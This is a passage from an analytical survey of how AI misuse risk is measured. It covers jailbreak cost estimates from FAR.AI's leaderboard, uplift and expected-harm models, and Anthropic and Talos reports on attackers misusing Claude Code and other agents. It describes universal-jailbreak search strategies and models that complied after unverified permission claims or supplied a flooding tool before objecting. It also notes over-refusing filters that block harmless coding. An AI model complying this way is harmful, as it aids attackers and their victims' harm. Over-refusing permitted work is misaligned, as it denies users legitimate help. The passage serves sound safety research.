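The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert's list was half as long. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker with the same experience would need to try only one to three combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak, so knowledge can replace most of the spending. However, one person made the list, and other experts might do better or worse.

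Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because adaptive searches cost too much to run on so many combinations. They fixed every message in advance, including any follow-up, so the simulated attacker could not adapt to refusals. Citing FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes the test as a minimum that any deployed model should meet.

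The leaderboard comes with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a developer's safeguards to stop known or easily discovered versions of these jailbreaks from reliably producing dangerous help. FAR.AI chose this level because other developers' defences already achieve it. Failing is therefore good evidence that safeguards are weak, but passing shows only that the model resists common, fixed attacks. In this respect the standard resembles the capped tests of Common Criteria.

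### Two prices for the same jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are expected costs per success. They imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a real attacker may need only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried.

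This attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to establish fairly reliably that a jailbreak is universal. If 10% of combinations passed the first test, the attacker would make an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. The estimate also rises when the successful combinations are close variants of each other, because an attacker is then looking for one weakness rather than several.

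By this method, a first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the search found none for either model. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

The two methods rank the models in the same order but differ on which domains are weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the second method, hacking is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. The second method gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely pass, which probably explains the reversal. A developer using these costs to decide which domain to fix first would start with hacking under the first method, but would leave it until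 last of the four under the second.

The full report does not support the launch post's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. None of the jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology, and most of those from the random search worked in only one domain.

### Why "more than $14,200" is not proof of security

Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal jailbreak at more than $14,200 in every domain for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is only a lower bound, which statisticians call a censored value, because the search ended before any attempt succeeded.

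If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance that n random ones would all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If about 0.3% of combinations work, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is 5%. So after 1,000 failures, a researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work. Timm and colleagues used this rule, known as the rule of three, to calculate their minimum price.

Even a 0.3% share would mean 300,000 jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The true number may well be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 300,000.

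The minimum also applies only to someone who picks combinations at random from FAR.AI's building blocks. An adaptive attacker may succeed much sooner. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop improving. The lack of adaptive attacks therefore matters most for the two models with no recorded failures.

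The figure cannot be used to rank the two models either. The same $14,200 appears for Claude, GPT, and the biology results of Grok and Gemini, so it mainly reflects how much testing FAR.AI did.

The automatic grader adds another uncertainty. It missed 23.6% of the successes that humans identified in a sample of 600 answers. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The rate evidently varies, since hundreds of jailbreaks passed, but the grader may have rejected some that deserved to pass. The human labels included no successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models in the sample, so the grader's miss rate for those models is unknown.

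The result still has value, because the same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two models and none for the other two. That difference is far too large for grading errors to explain, and it shows that Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped a class of attack that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had not.

### Whose budget?

Each of these measures fits a different person.

| Source | What counts as spending | Who would face roughly this cost |
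|---|---|---|
| Boreiko and colleagues, Ehghaghi and colleagues | Computation | Someone running an open model on their own hardware |
| Menon and Cheng | Calls to the target model | Someone whom the developer could detect |
| Irregular | Money for all attempts | Someone who can fail repeatedly without consequences |
| Timm and colleagues | Fees for using the model | A beginner who already has FAR.AI's toolkit |

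The last of these people may not exist. FAR.AI's price leaves out the labour of building the toolkit, collecting the building blocks and preparing the test requests. A beginner without the toolkit would have to do some of that work, and an experienced attacker could skip most of the random search. Someone who wants the answer to one question doesn't need a universal jailbreak and could stop at the first useful reply. Timm and colleagues accept that their figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating actual prices.

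AISI measures expert time instead. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 7 hours of work would cost $700, more than FAR.AI estimated for either of the models it broke. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but labour could easily be the largest part of an attack's cost. These figures don't measure how many attackers would put in 7 hours, or whether they would try another company's model instead.

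Gray Swan's more recent *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses another unit, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It tests models with attacks that the security company collects partly through public contests. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini and 2.9% for GPT. At those rates, an attacker would need on average about 18 attempts to get chemical weapons help from Gemini and 71 from GPT. A single success achieves much less than a universal jailbreak, so GPT-6.2 Astra's figures do not contradict the clean result that FAR.AI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

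Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that, like FAR.AI's test, covers common jailbreak techniques, but it also rewards models for answering harmless questions. FAR.AI's test doesn't check for this, so a model that refused everything would pass. Developers are also beginning to grade individual jailbreaks by effort. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

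In Gray Swan's contest in late November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded, or about one in 36. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded even once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but an average of 36 messages per success would still be far too high for the best participants and far too low for most of the rest.

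## Weighting attacks by expected harm, 2025 to 2026

A developer who knows how long a jailbreak takes to find still has to estimate how many attackers would spend that long, and how much harm they would do afterwards. If finding one takes several weeks, nearly everyone who attacks chatbots for fun would give up, but someone who has been planning an attack for a year might only be delayed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combined these quantities in one calculation.

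A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this example, a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a tolerated amount of expected harm, T. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The argument uses both meanings of robustness, because skilled testers look for the best attacks they can find and the developer then estimates how many real attackers would have the patience to do the same.

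### From evasion time to expected harm

The developer first pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The testers can take the requests in any order, word them however they like, and buy jailbreaks on the black market if a novice could afford them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).

Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer adds time to a tester's total instead. A second team tries to get past the identity checks on new accounts to estimate how much time to add. The test produces a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests answered. The testers should be more skilled than novices, so their times should overstate the risk.

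The calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, needs seven inputs:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
- p_none(t), the chance of success after time t if the AI assistant does not exist
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
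- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice makes per week to the unguarded assistant
- E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests

The last input comes from the safeguard test. Experts estimate the others, using tests of the assistant's abilities for p_pre and Q. The expected harm per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral takes the chance of success after each length of time, weights it by the share of attackers who spend that long, and adds up the results. The uplift is the difference between the expected harm with the guarded assistant and the expected harm without any assistant:

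U = R_post − R_none.

R_post requires a success curve for the guarded assistant, p_post, which comes from shifting the unguarded curve to the right:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

For example, a novice who makes 10 requests a week needs 4 weeks to make 40. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 10 weeks, their chance of success in week 14 is the same as it would have been in week 4 with an unguarded assistant.

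The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre where its definitions call for p_none, which is almost certainly a misprint. The printed formula implies that a world without the assistant would be as dangerous as one with an unguarded assistant, so any safeguard that delayed attackers would seem to make the world safer than having no assistant.

### Ten attempts a year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make 10 attempts a year. Of the novices, 60% give up after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 10% after 40 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without AI and 0.5 points with an unguarded assistant. The safeguards take 10 weeks to evade, and the assistant gives no help until then.

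| Attackers give up after | Expected successes per year without AI | With an unguarded assistant | With safeguards that take 10 weeks to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (60%) | 0.024 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 12 weeks (30%) | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 40 weeks (10%) | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from 0.40 successes a year to 0.08. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the assistant would add $80 million a year in expected harm instead of $400 million, and the developer would compare the $80 million with T.

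With safeguards, the most persistent tenth of attackers account for 83% of successes, up from 40% without them. The safeguards reduce these attackers' chance of success by only a quarter, compared with nine-tenths for everyone else. A developer who knew only that attackers spend 10 weeks on average would miss this risk, because an attacker who gave up after exactly 10 weeks would get no help from the assistant.

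The result is therefore very sensitive to the number of persistent attackers. If they made up 5% of the total instead of 10%, and the 4-week group grew by the same amount, the guarded assistant would allow about 0.11 successes a year. If they made up 20%, it would allow 0.33. With 10 attempts a year, those shares mean one persistent attacker every two years or two every year, a difference too small for chat logs and surveys to detect.

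The concentration of expected successes among persistent attackers also depends on attackers having to beat the safeguards only once. If the developer instead keeps patching jailbreaks and banning accounts, so that every week of useful work requires another week of evasion, expected successes rise from the 0.18 a year in the table to 0.25, but successes by persistent attackers fall from 0.15 to 0.10. Continual patching and banning is therefore better if a persistent attacker's success does more than 2.4 times as much damage as anyone else's. The uplift model uses the same D for every attacker, so under that model expected harm would always be lower with safeguards that attackers have to beat only once.

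The subtraction is also flawed because Clymer and colleagues assume that novices keep making the same requests to the assistant however long evasion takes. In the table, the 4-week group never succeeds with the guarded assistant, although each member would have had a 0.4% chance without using it. If every attacker chose the option with the better chance of success, expected successes would be 0.21 and the uplift 0.11, all of it from the persistent tenth of attackers.

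A longer barrier makes the error worse. If evasion took 20 weeks, the model would give 0.10 successes both with the guarded assistant and without AI, an uplift of zero. But persistent attackers would still be two and a half times as likely to succeed with the assistant as without it (10% against 4%). An apparent loss among impatient attackers, who could stop using the assistant, would cancel out this real gain.

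Actual evasion times may be much shorter than 10 weeks. Davies reported a time of 7 hours for AISI's expert testers. That delay would reduce expected successes only from 0.50 to 0.49, assuming a 40-hour week and a jailbreak that keeps working. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives prices in dollars, which would have to be converted into an attacker's time to be used in this calculation.

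### How well anyone knows the inputs

AISI, whose staff helped write the safety case, wants developers to be able to set thresholds for safeguard tests that correspond to a given level of risk. Setting such thresholds requires reasonable estimates of the other inputs. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and warn against relying on it when a decision depends on the details.

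They also list six assumptions, acknowledge that some are false, and argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. If a capable assistant attracted twice as many attackers, the guarded assistant in the worked case would allow 0.36 successes a year instead of 0.18. Another is that attempts are independent, which fails if one attacker shares a jailbreak with the others. A third is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.

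AI's effect on the chance of success is also hard to measure. Researchers can run an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with an AI model and a control group attempts it without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research should treat uplift over conventional tools as a core measure. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the results depend on who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which tasks the researchers choose.

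For biological weapons, the evidence also varies with how much of the process a trial covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large gains in access to information, but low and uncertain gains across the full sequence of steps in an attack. These gains have not risen steadily from one generation of models to the next. One 2025 result it lists is a 1.97-fold improvement in protocol scores.

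Uncertainty about how much the AI helps attackers can matter as much as uncertainty about the safeguards. In the worked case, the unguarded assistant multiplied the weekly chance of success by five. If it only doubled that chance, it would allow 0.20 successes a year. With safeguards that took 10 weeks to evade, a persistent attacker would have a 6% chance of success instead of 4%, and nobody else would gain from using the assistant. The uplift would then be 0.02 successes a year, less than a fifth of the 0.11 calculated the same way for the fivefold case.

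Clymer and colleagues limit their argument to novices who follow one route to harm, and the developer must show separately that the assistant adds no serious risk in other ways. They think such an argument is hard to make when there are many possible routes or when answering a few requests could do great damage. The limit to novices may be the most important restriction, since someone who works on an attack for 40 weeks may well have gained some expertise by the end.

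### When a universal jailbreak leaks

If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, nobody else has to spend 10 weeks looking for one. Expected successes in the worked case then eventually return to 0.50 a year, the same as with no safeguards, so the developer needs to know how quickly this happens.

Clymer and colleagues studied the question with a simulation. Novices start their attempts at random times, the safeguards suddenly stop working, and the researchers record how the frequency of successful attacks changes over many runs. With their example inputs, risk exceeded T three months after the jailbreak appeared. They assumed that the developer could improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it had enough time to respond.

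The simulation adds three assumptions to those of the uplift model. First, an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves exactly like one that never had any. Second, an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and on the assistant available to them. Third, the leak does not change how many people attempt an attack, or when.

The second assumption lets the researchers model people who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears. They find the point on the unguarded curve that matches the attacker's progress so far and continue from there. In the worked case, someone who has spent 6 weeks on evasion has made no progress, so they start from zero and have a 3% chance of success by week 12, compared with 1% without the leak. The printed pseudo-code appears to count progress made before the leak twice. If the researchers' program did the same,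 it would have made the risk rise too quickly, which would not have made the developer look safer.

The three-month lag depends heavily on the inputs. The simulation counts a success when an attempt ends, and on that basis the annual rate in the worked case rises from 0.18 to 0.33 within 4 weeks of the leak, reaches 0.45 after 12 weeks and returns to 0.50 only after 40. A developer who tolerated 0.30 successes a year would have less than a month before the rate passed that limit. All of the early increase comes from people who would otherwise have given up before or soon after getting past the safeguards, because the persistent attackers who finish in those weeks had already evaded the safeguards without help.

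The third assumption is also doubtful. A widely publicized, working jailbreak could easily attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave attacks that fast as an open problem.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a response to a safeguard bypass that took less than a month. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls in response on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.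 The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

This shows that a developer can withdraw a model and strengthen its safeguards within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. But it was an easy test because, by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was narrow and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company also learned of the jailbreak from researchers within days of release, whereas an attacker might keep one secret until it was most useful.

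### Weighting harms by how hard they are to carry out

The uplift model estimates the risk from one route to harm, such as a particular type of weapon. Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, instead compared very different requests, from threatening messages to nuclear weapons. They object that attack success rates count every answered request equally, even though some answers are much easier to act on than others. Their measure is

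expected harm = severity × probability of execution, given the model's response.

The probability of execution falls as the execution cost rises. Execution cost includes the expertise, equipment and time someone needs after getting an answer, as well as legal obstacles, but not the effort of evading a safeguard. Chen and colleagues rate both severity and execution cost from 1 to 5, and their labelling instructions add a 0 for harmless requests.

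| Level | Severity | Execution cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor, such as misleading individuals | Basic internet skills at most |
| 2 | Moderate, such as harassment or common scams | Some technical knowledge |
| 3 | Severe, such as significant help with dangerous weapons | Solid technical expertise |
| 4 | Catastrophic, such as strengthening a state's weapons programme | Expert skills and significant resources |
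| 5 | A threat to civilisation or the human species | World-class expertise and extensive resources |

Chen and colleagues used automatic moderation tools to find unsafe requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a larger edition of WildChat, the two collections of conversations from free chatbot websites. The mean execution cost of these requests was 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat. In four widely used safety benchmarks, it averaged about 1.8, which is 1.47 times as high. Most harmful requests on these websites therefore seem to concern things almost anyone could do, while the benchmarks contain more requests that would be difficult to act on.

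Chen and colleagues then examined which requests models refuse. Among requests with a severity of 3, one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models answered 6.9% at cost level 1, 0.7% at level 4 and none at level 5. They call this pattern "inverse risk calibration", because models refuse requests for hard-to-carry-out harms more reliably than requests for easy ones of the same severity. They also report that attackers can exploit it to make existing jailbreaks up to twice as successful.

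The finding is a good reason to test models on common, low-skill harms. But "vulnerable" is a strong word for a model that refused more than 93% of severe requests that were easy to carry out. The severity levels are also broad. Level 3 includes help with both advanced hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a difficult request at that level could threaten far more people than an easy one. The model may have been responding to differences in severity that the scale is too coarse to record.

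Evidence from inside a model does not quite fit the claim either. Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when Llama 3.2 3B was inclined to refuse. The probe detected this inclination most often for requests at cost level 5, in about 80% of cases, followed by level 1, at a little over 60%. It did so least often at levels 2 and 3, at a little over 40%. This suggests that the requests least likely to trigger a refusal are moderately difficult to carry out, not the easiest.

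### What the execution score measures

Chen and colleagues weight what happens after a model answers, but not how likely each attacker is. In the population measure E(S), execution cost would affect only the harm that attackers do after getting past the safeguards. Execution cost also has a single score for everyone, although making a dangerous chemical is much harder for a teenager than for a chemist with a laboratory.

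The two chat logs give some information about how common requests are, but frequent requests for help with a crime don't necessarily mean that the crime itself is common. The attacks in such logs also take few resources to carry out, which is roughly what one would expect even if a few skilled attackers were working elsewhere.

Multiplying the two scores can misrank attacks because a five-point scale does not specify how much each step changes harm or likelihood. Suppose the likelihood of execution halves with each step in cost. A scam with severity 2 and cost 1 scores 2 × 1 = 2, while a weapon with severity 4 and cost 4 scores 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, so the scam appears four times as important. But if each step in severity means a hundred times as much harm, the weapon's expected harm is 1,250 times the scam's.

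Anthropic's 2026 draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks comes closer to addressing this, because each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. The first score is a form of uplift, and a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that helps find the Log4Shell software flaw, which would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The last two scores partly reflect how many people could use a jailbreak, although the scale does not count attackers.

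Another reason for doubt is that a language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned both scores in Chen and colleagues' data. On 115 requests that people had rated for execution cost, it gave the same score as the people 68% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time, with an average error of 0.36 points. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of requests, but if the model consistently rated benchmark questions as more difficult because of their wording, that bias would remain in the averages, and the gap between benchmarks and chat logs is only about 0.6 points.

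The severity and execution cost scores also overlap. The instructions for rating severity include how much expertise someone would need to act on the request, which is part of execution cost. The labelling model also receives only the request, not the answer, and a detailed answer could let a patient amateur do a task that would otherwise need an expert. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate this kind of uplift.

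Automatic judgements can be badly wrong even on the simpler question of whether an attack worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one attack on 50 requests and three models. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured only by checking for typical refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 repeated the request instead of answering it.

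### Casualties per incident

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, avoided abstract severity scales by estimating casualties. They treat an AI model's instructions for making a weapon as a series of steps, all of which must succeed. If pᵢ is the chance that step i works, then

MOCET score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × expected casualties from a successful attack.

Multiplying this score by the number of attempts per year gives a cumulative score. Kim and Potluri estimated each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar entries in a dataset drawn from benchmarks and other texts. They took casualty figures from past attacks. They tested a small open model, based on Llama 3, that someone had retrained to refuse less.

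| Weapon | Chance that the instructions work | Casualties per attempt | Casualties per year at 30 attempts | Chance according to two human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 0.82% | 18.94 | 568 | 0.5% |
| Anthrax | 1.18% | 0.58 | 17.5 | 16.5% |

The two methods roughly agree on sarin but differ by a factor of 14 on anthrax. With the experts' figure, anthrax would cause about 245 casualties a year instead of 17.5. Kim and Potluri interpret the comparison as partial support for their method and say that the scores are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the gap on anthrax is more than an order of magnitude.

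Multiplying many probabilities compounds errors that all go in the same direction. Kim and Potluri calculate that deviations of about 10% in the step probabilities change the result by only about 1%, but this applies to deviations that balance out. If every step in a ten-step process were 10% less likely to work than estimated, the true chance of success would be 35% of the calculated one.

The figure of 30 attempts a year is even less certain. It is the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, which the researchers use as a stand-in for the number of people who would try to make such a weapon. This in effect assumes that every mass murderer would try to use sarin instead. At a success rate of 0.82%, 30 attempts a year would produce a successful attack about every four years. Kim and Potluri's table lists five major sarin attacks worldwide since 1975, or about one every ten years.

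Their scores do not measure uplift, because they do not subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They also leave out the time an attacker needs to evade safeguards, which would matter little for an open model that readily complies. Kim and Potluri think the scores are still reliable for comparing safety measures, because a model that gives worse instructions gets a lower score. That is reasonable for ranking versions of one model, where the same casualty figures and attempt rate apply, but the annual totals should carry very little weight.

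### Experts disagree most about the number of attackers

Crime that causes financial damage should provide better data than weapons that terrorists have rarely used. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated expected yearly losses as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They applied this to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they allowed AI to change all four factors, including the number of attackers. In seven of the nine cases, expected losses were higher with the AI systems available in 2025 than without AI. No single factor consistently explained most of the change, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

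Most of these estimates came from a language model role-playing various experts. Murray and colleagues also asked nine cybersecurity specialists about one case, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The specialists differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do, than about the chance that each step of an attack succeeds. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the specialists' estimates of the total increase in risk were far higher, in some cases more than ten times as high.

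Part of this difference is mathematical, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues also describe a shortage of data. Attackers publish very little about themselves, and what they do reveal is usually about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and sometimes they don't report those either. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet.

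## Who was caught misusing deployed models, 2025 to 2026

AI companies can see attackers who never post in public, because they have access to users' conversations. Several now publish reports on the people they ban. The most detailed count is in Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for hacking-related misuse of Claude between March 2025 and March 2026.

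### How Anthropic graded 832 accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. The researchers chose 832 whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so these are not a random sample of the accounts Anthropic banned.

The researchers summarised what each account had done, picked out the individual actions and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. For example, logging in remotely is one technique for "lateral movement", the tactic of moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, which covered all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques.

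| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most attackers therefore used Claude to prepare attacks, and few used it to move through a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the attacker's threat profile, Claude's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Calculations of expected harm multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the result zero. With addition, an account whose owner wrote working malware still gets a score above zero even if there is no known victim. Adding is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but the scores are not estimates of expected harm, and the researchers say the scores do not predict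 whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, although they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The number of accounts of medium or higher risk for every low-risk account rose from about 0.50 in the first period to about 1.28 in the second. For better detection alone to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have to have become 2.5 times as good at finding and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the low-risk ones. That would be a large improvement in six months, so detection probably explains only part of the rise.

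The mix of activities also changed, with searches for user accounts inside a compromised network becoming 8.9% more common and phishing 8.6% less common. This could reflect a real shift towards later stages of attacks, or better detection of riskier accounts.

### Has orchestration replaced skill?

Guru and colleagues argue that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They use "orchestration" to mean building software that lets a model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input.

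Part of their evidence is that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

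However, the rest of the score includes how much Claude contributed. An expert who needs little help may score low on that component and still do great damage, so a weak correlation is partly a result of what the score measures. The correlation could be weakened further if the most skilled and dangerous people are also the best at avoiding detection, because the accounts that would have shown a strong link between skill and risk would be missing from the data.

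The other evidence is a single espionage campaign, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The attackers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out most of the campaign, and they compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did, so the number of techniques doesn't explain why it was so dangerous. Using an agent isn't enough to explain the difference either, since 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code.

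MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the 13,873 recorded actions do not measure it directly. The claim rests heavily on GTG-1002, whose operators were skilled. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and describes it as highly sophisticated. The campaign is good evidence that orchestration makes skilled attackers more dangerous, but it cannot show that unskilled attackers can use orchestration to the same effect.

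### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic calls these the most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse." They show how varied attackers are, but they can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

| Who | Skill and resources | Apparent motive | What they did |
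|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking operators | Custom malware that AI agents rebuilt when security software detected it | State espionage | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Separate operators with their own tools | Money | In one theft, took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
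| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Computing students and shared tools | Espionage | Targeted about 50 organisations |
| A French-speaking hacktivist | One person using stolen access to Claude | Politics | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A consultant in Mali | One engineer working for state intelligence | Surveillance | Built a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
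| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Existing expertise and hardware | Weapons development | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| A dating-app company in China | Staff, paid workers and several AI models | Fraud | Used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases in the table better support the narrower claim that such attacks no longer require many people, since none of the people involved is clearly a beginner. The hacktivist worked alone but developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular website system. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates", but one of the two students had interned at a security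 company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

Some evidence supports Anthropic's broader claim. The company reports that the ShinyHunters affiliates often may not have understood the systems they broke into and left the details to AI. Free attack software now provides much of what the GTG-1002 group had to build for itself, so orchestration should require less skill than it did in 2025.

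Some of the misuse needed no jailbreak. The dating-app company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange revealed that users thought they were talking to people.

Anthropic describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used the company's weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited help. In two other cases, scientists studied venoms and toxins largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to block research that could lead to either a medicine or a poison.

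Anthropic argues that attackers who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated. Testing safeguards with blunt requests for weapons therefore measures how well they work against the least careful people. A trained scientist with bad intentions could ask questions that look like normal research, and a better search for jailbreaks would not reveal that weakness. The company now thinks it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

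### What attackers' own logs contain

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, provides evidence that does not depend on an AI company's choice of cases. It studies records of attackers' conversations with coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

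Talos found that safeguards gave little protection. Most attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, and an unverified claim to have permission was often enough. Some models refused, and one attacker responded by switching to a model without safeguards, which complied.

Talos reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Anthropic's about skill, finding that attackers' existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. One operator with little understanding of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tool, and the operator then struggled to get it to fix problems. Another, a junior to intermediate security tester, had a model try around 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. By contrast, the operators of Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit, used it to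 compromise a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, without human involvement during the attacks.

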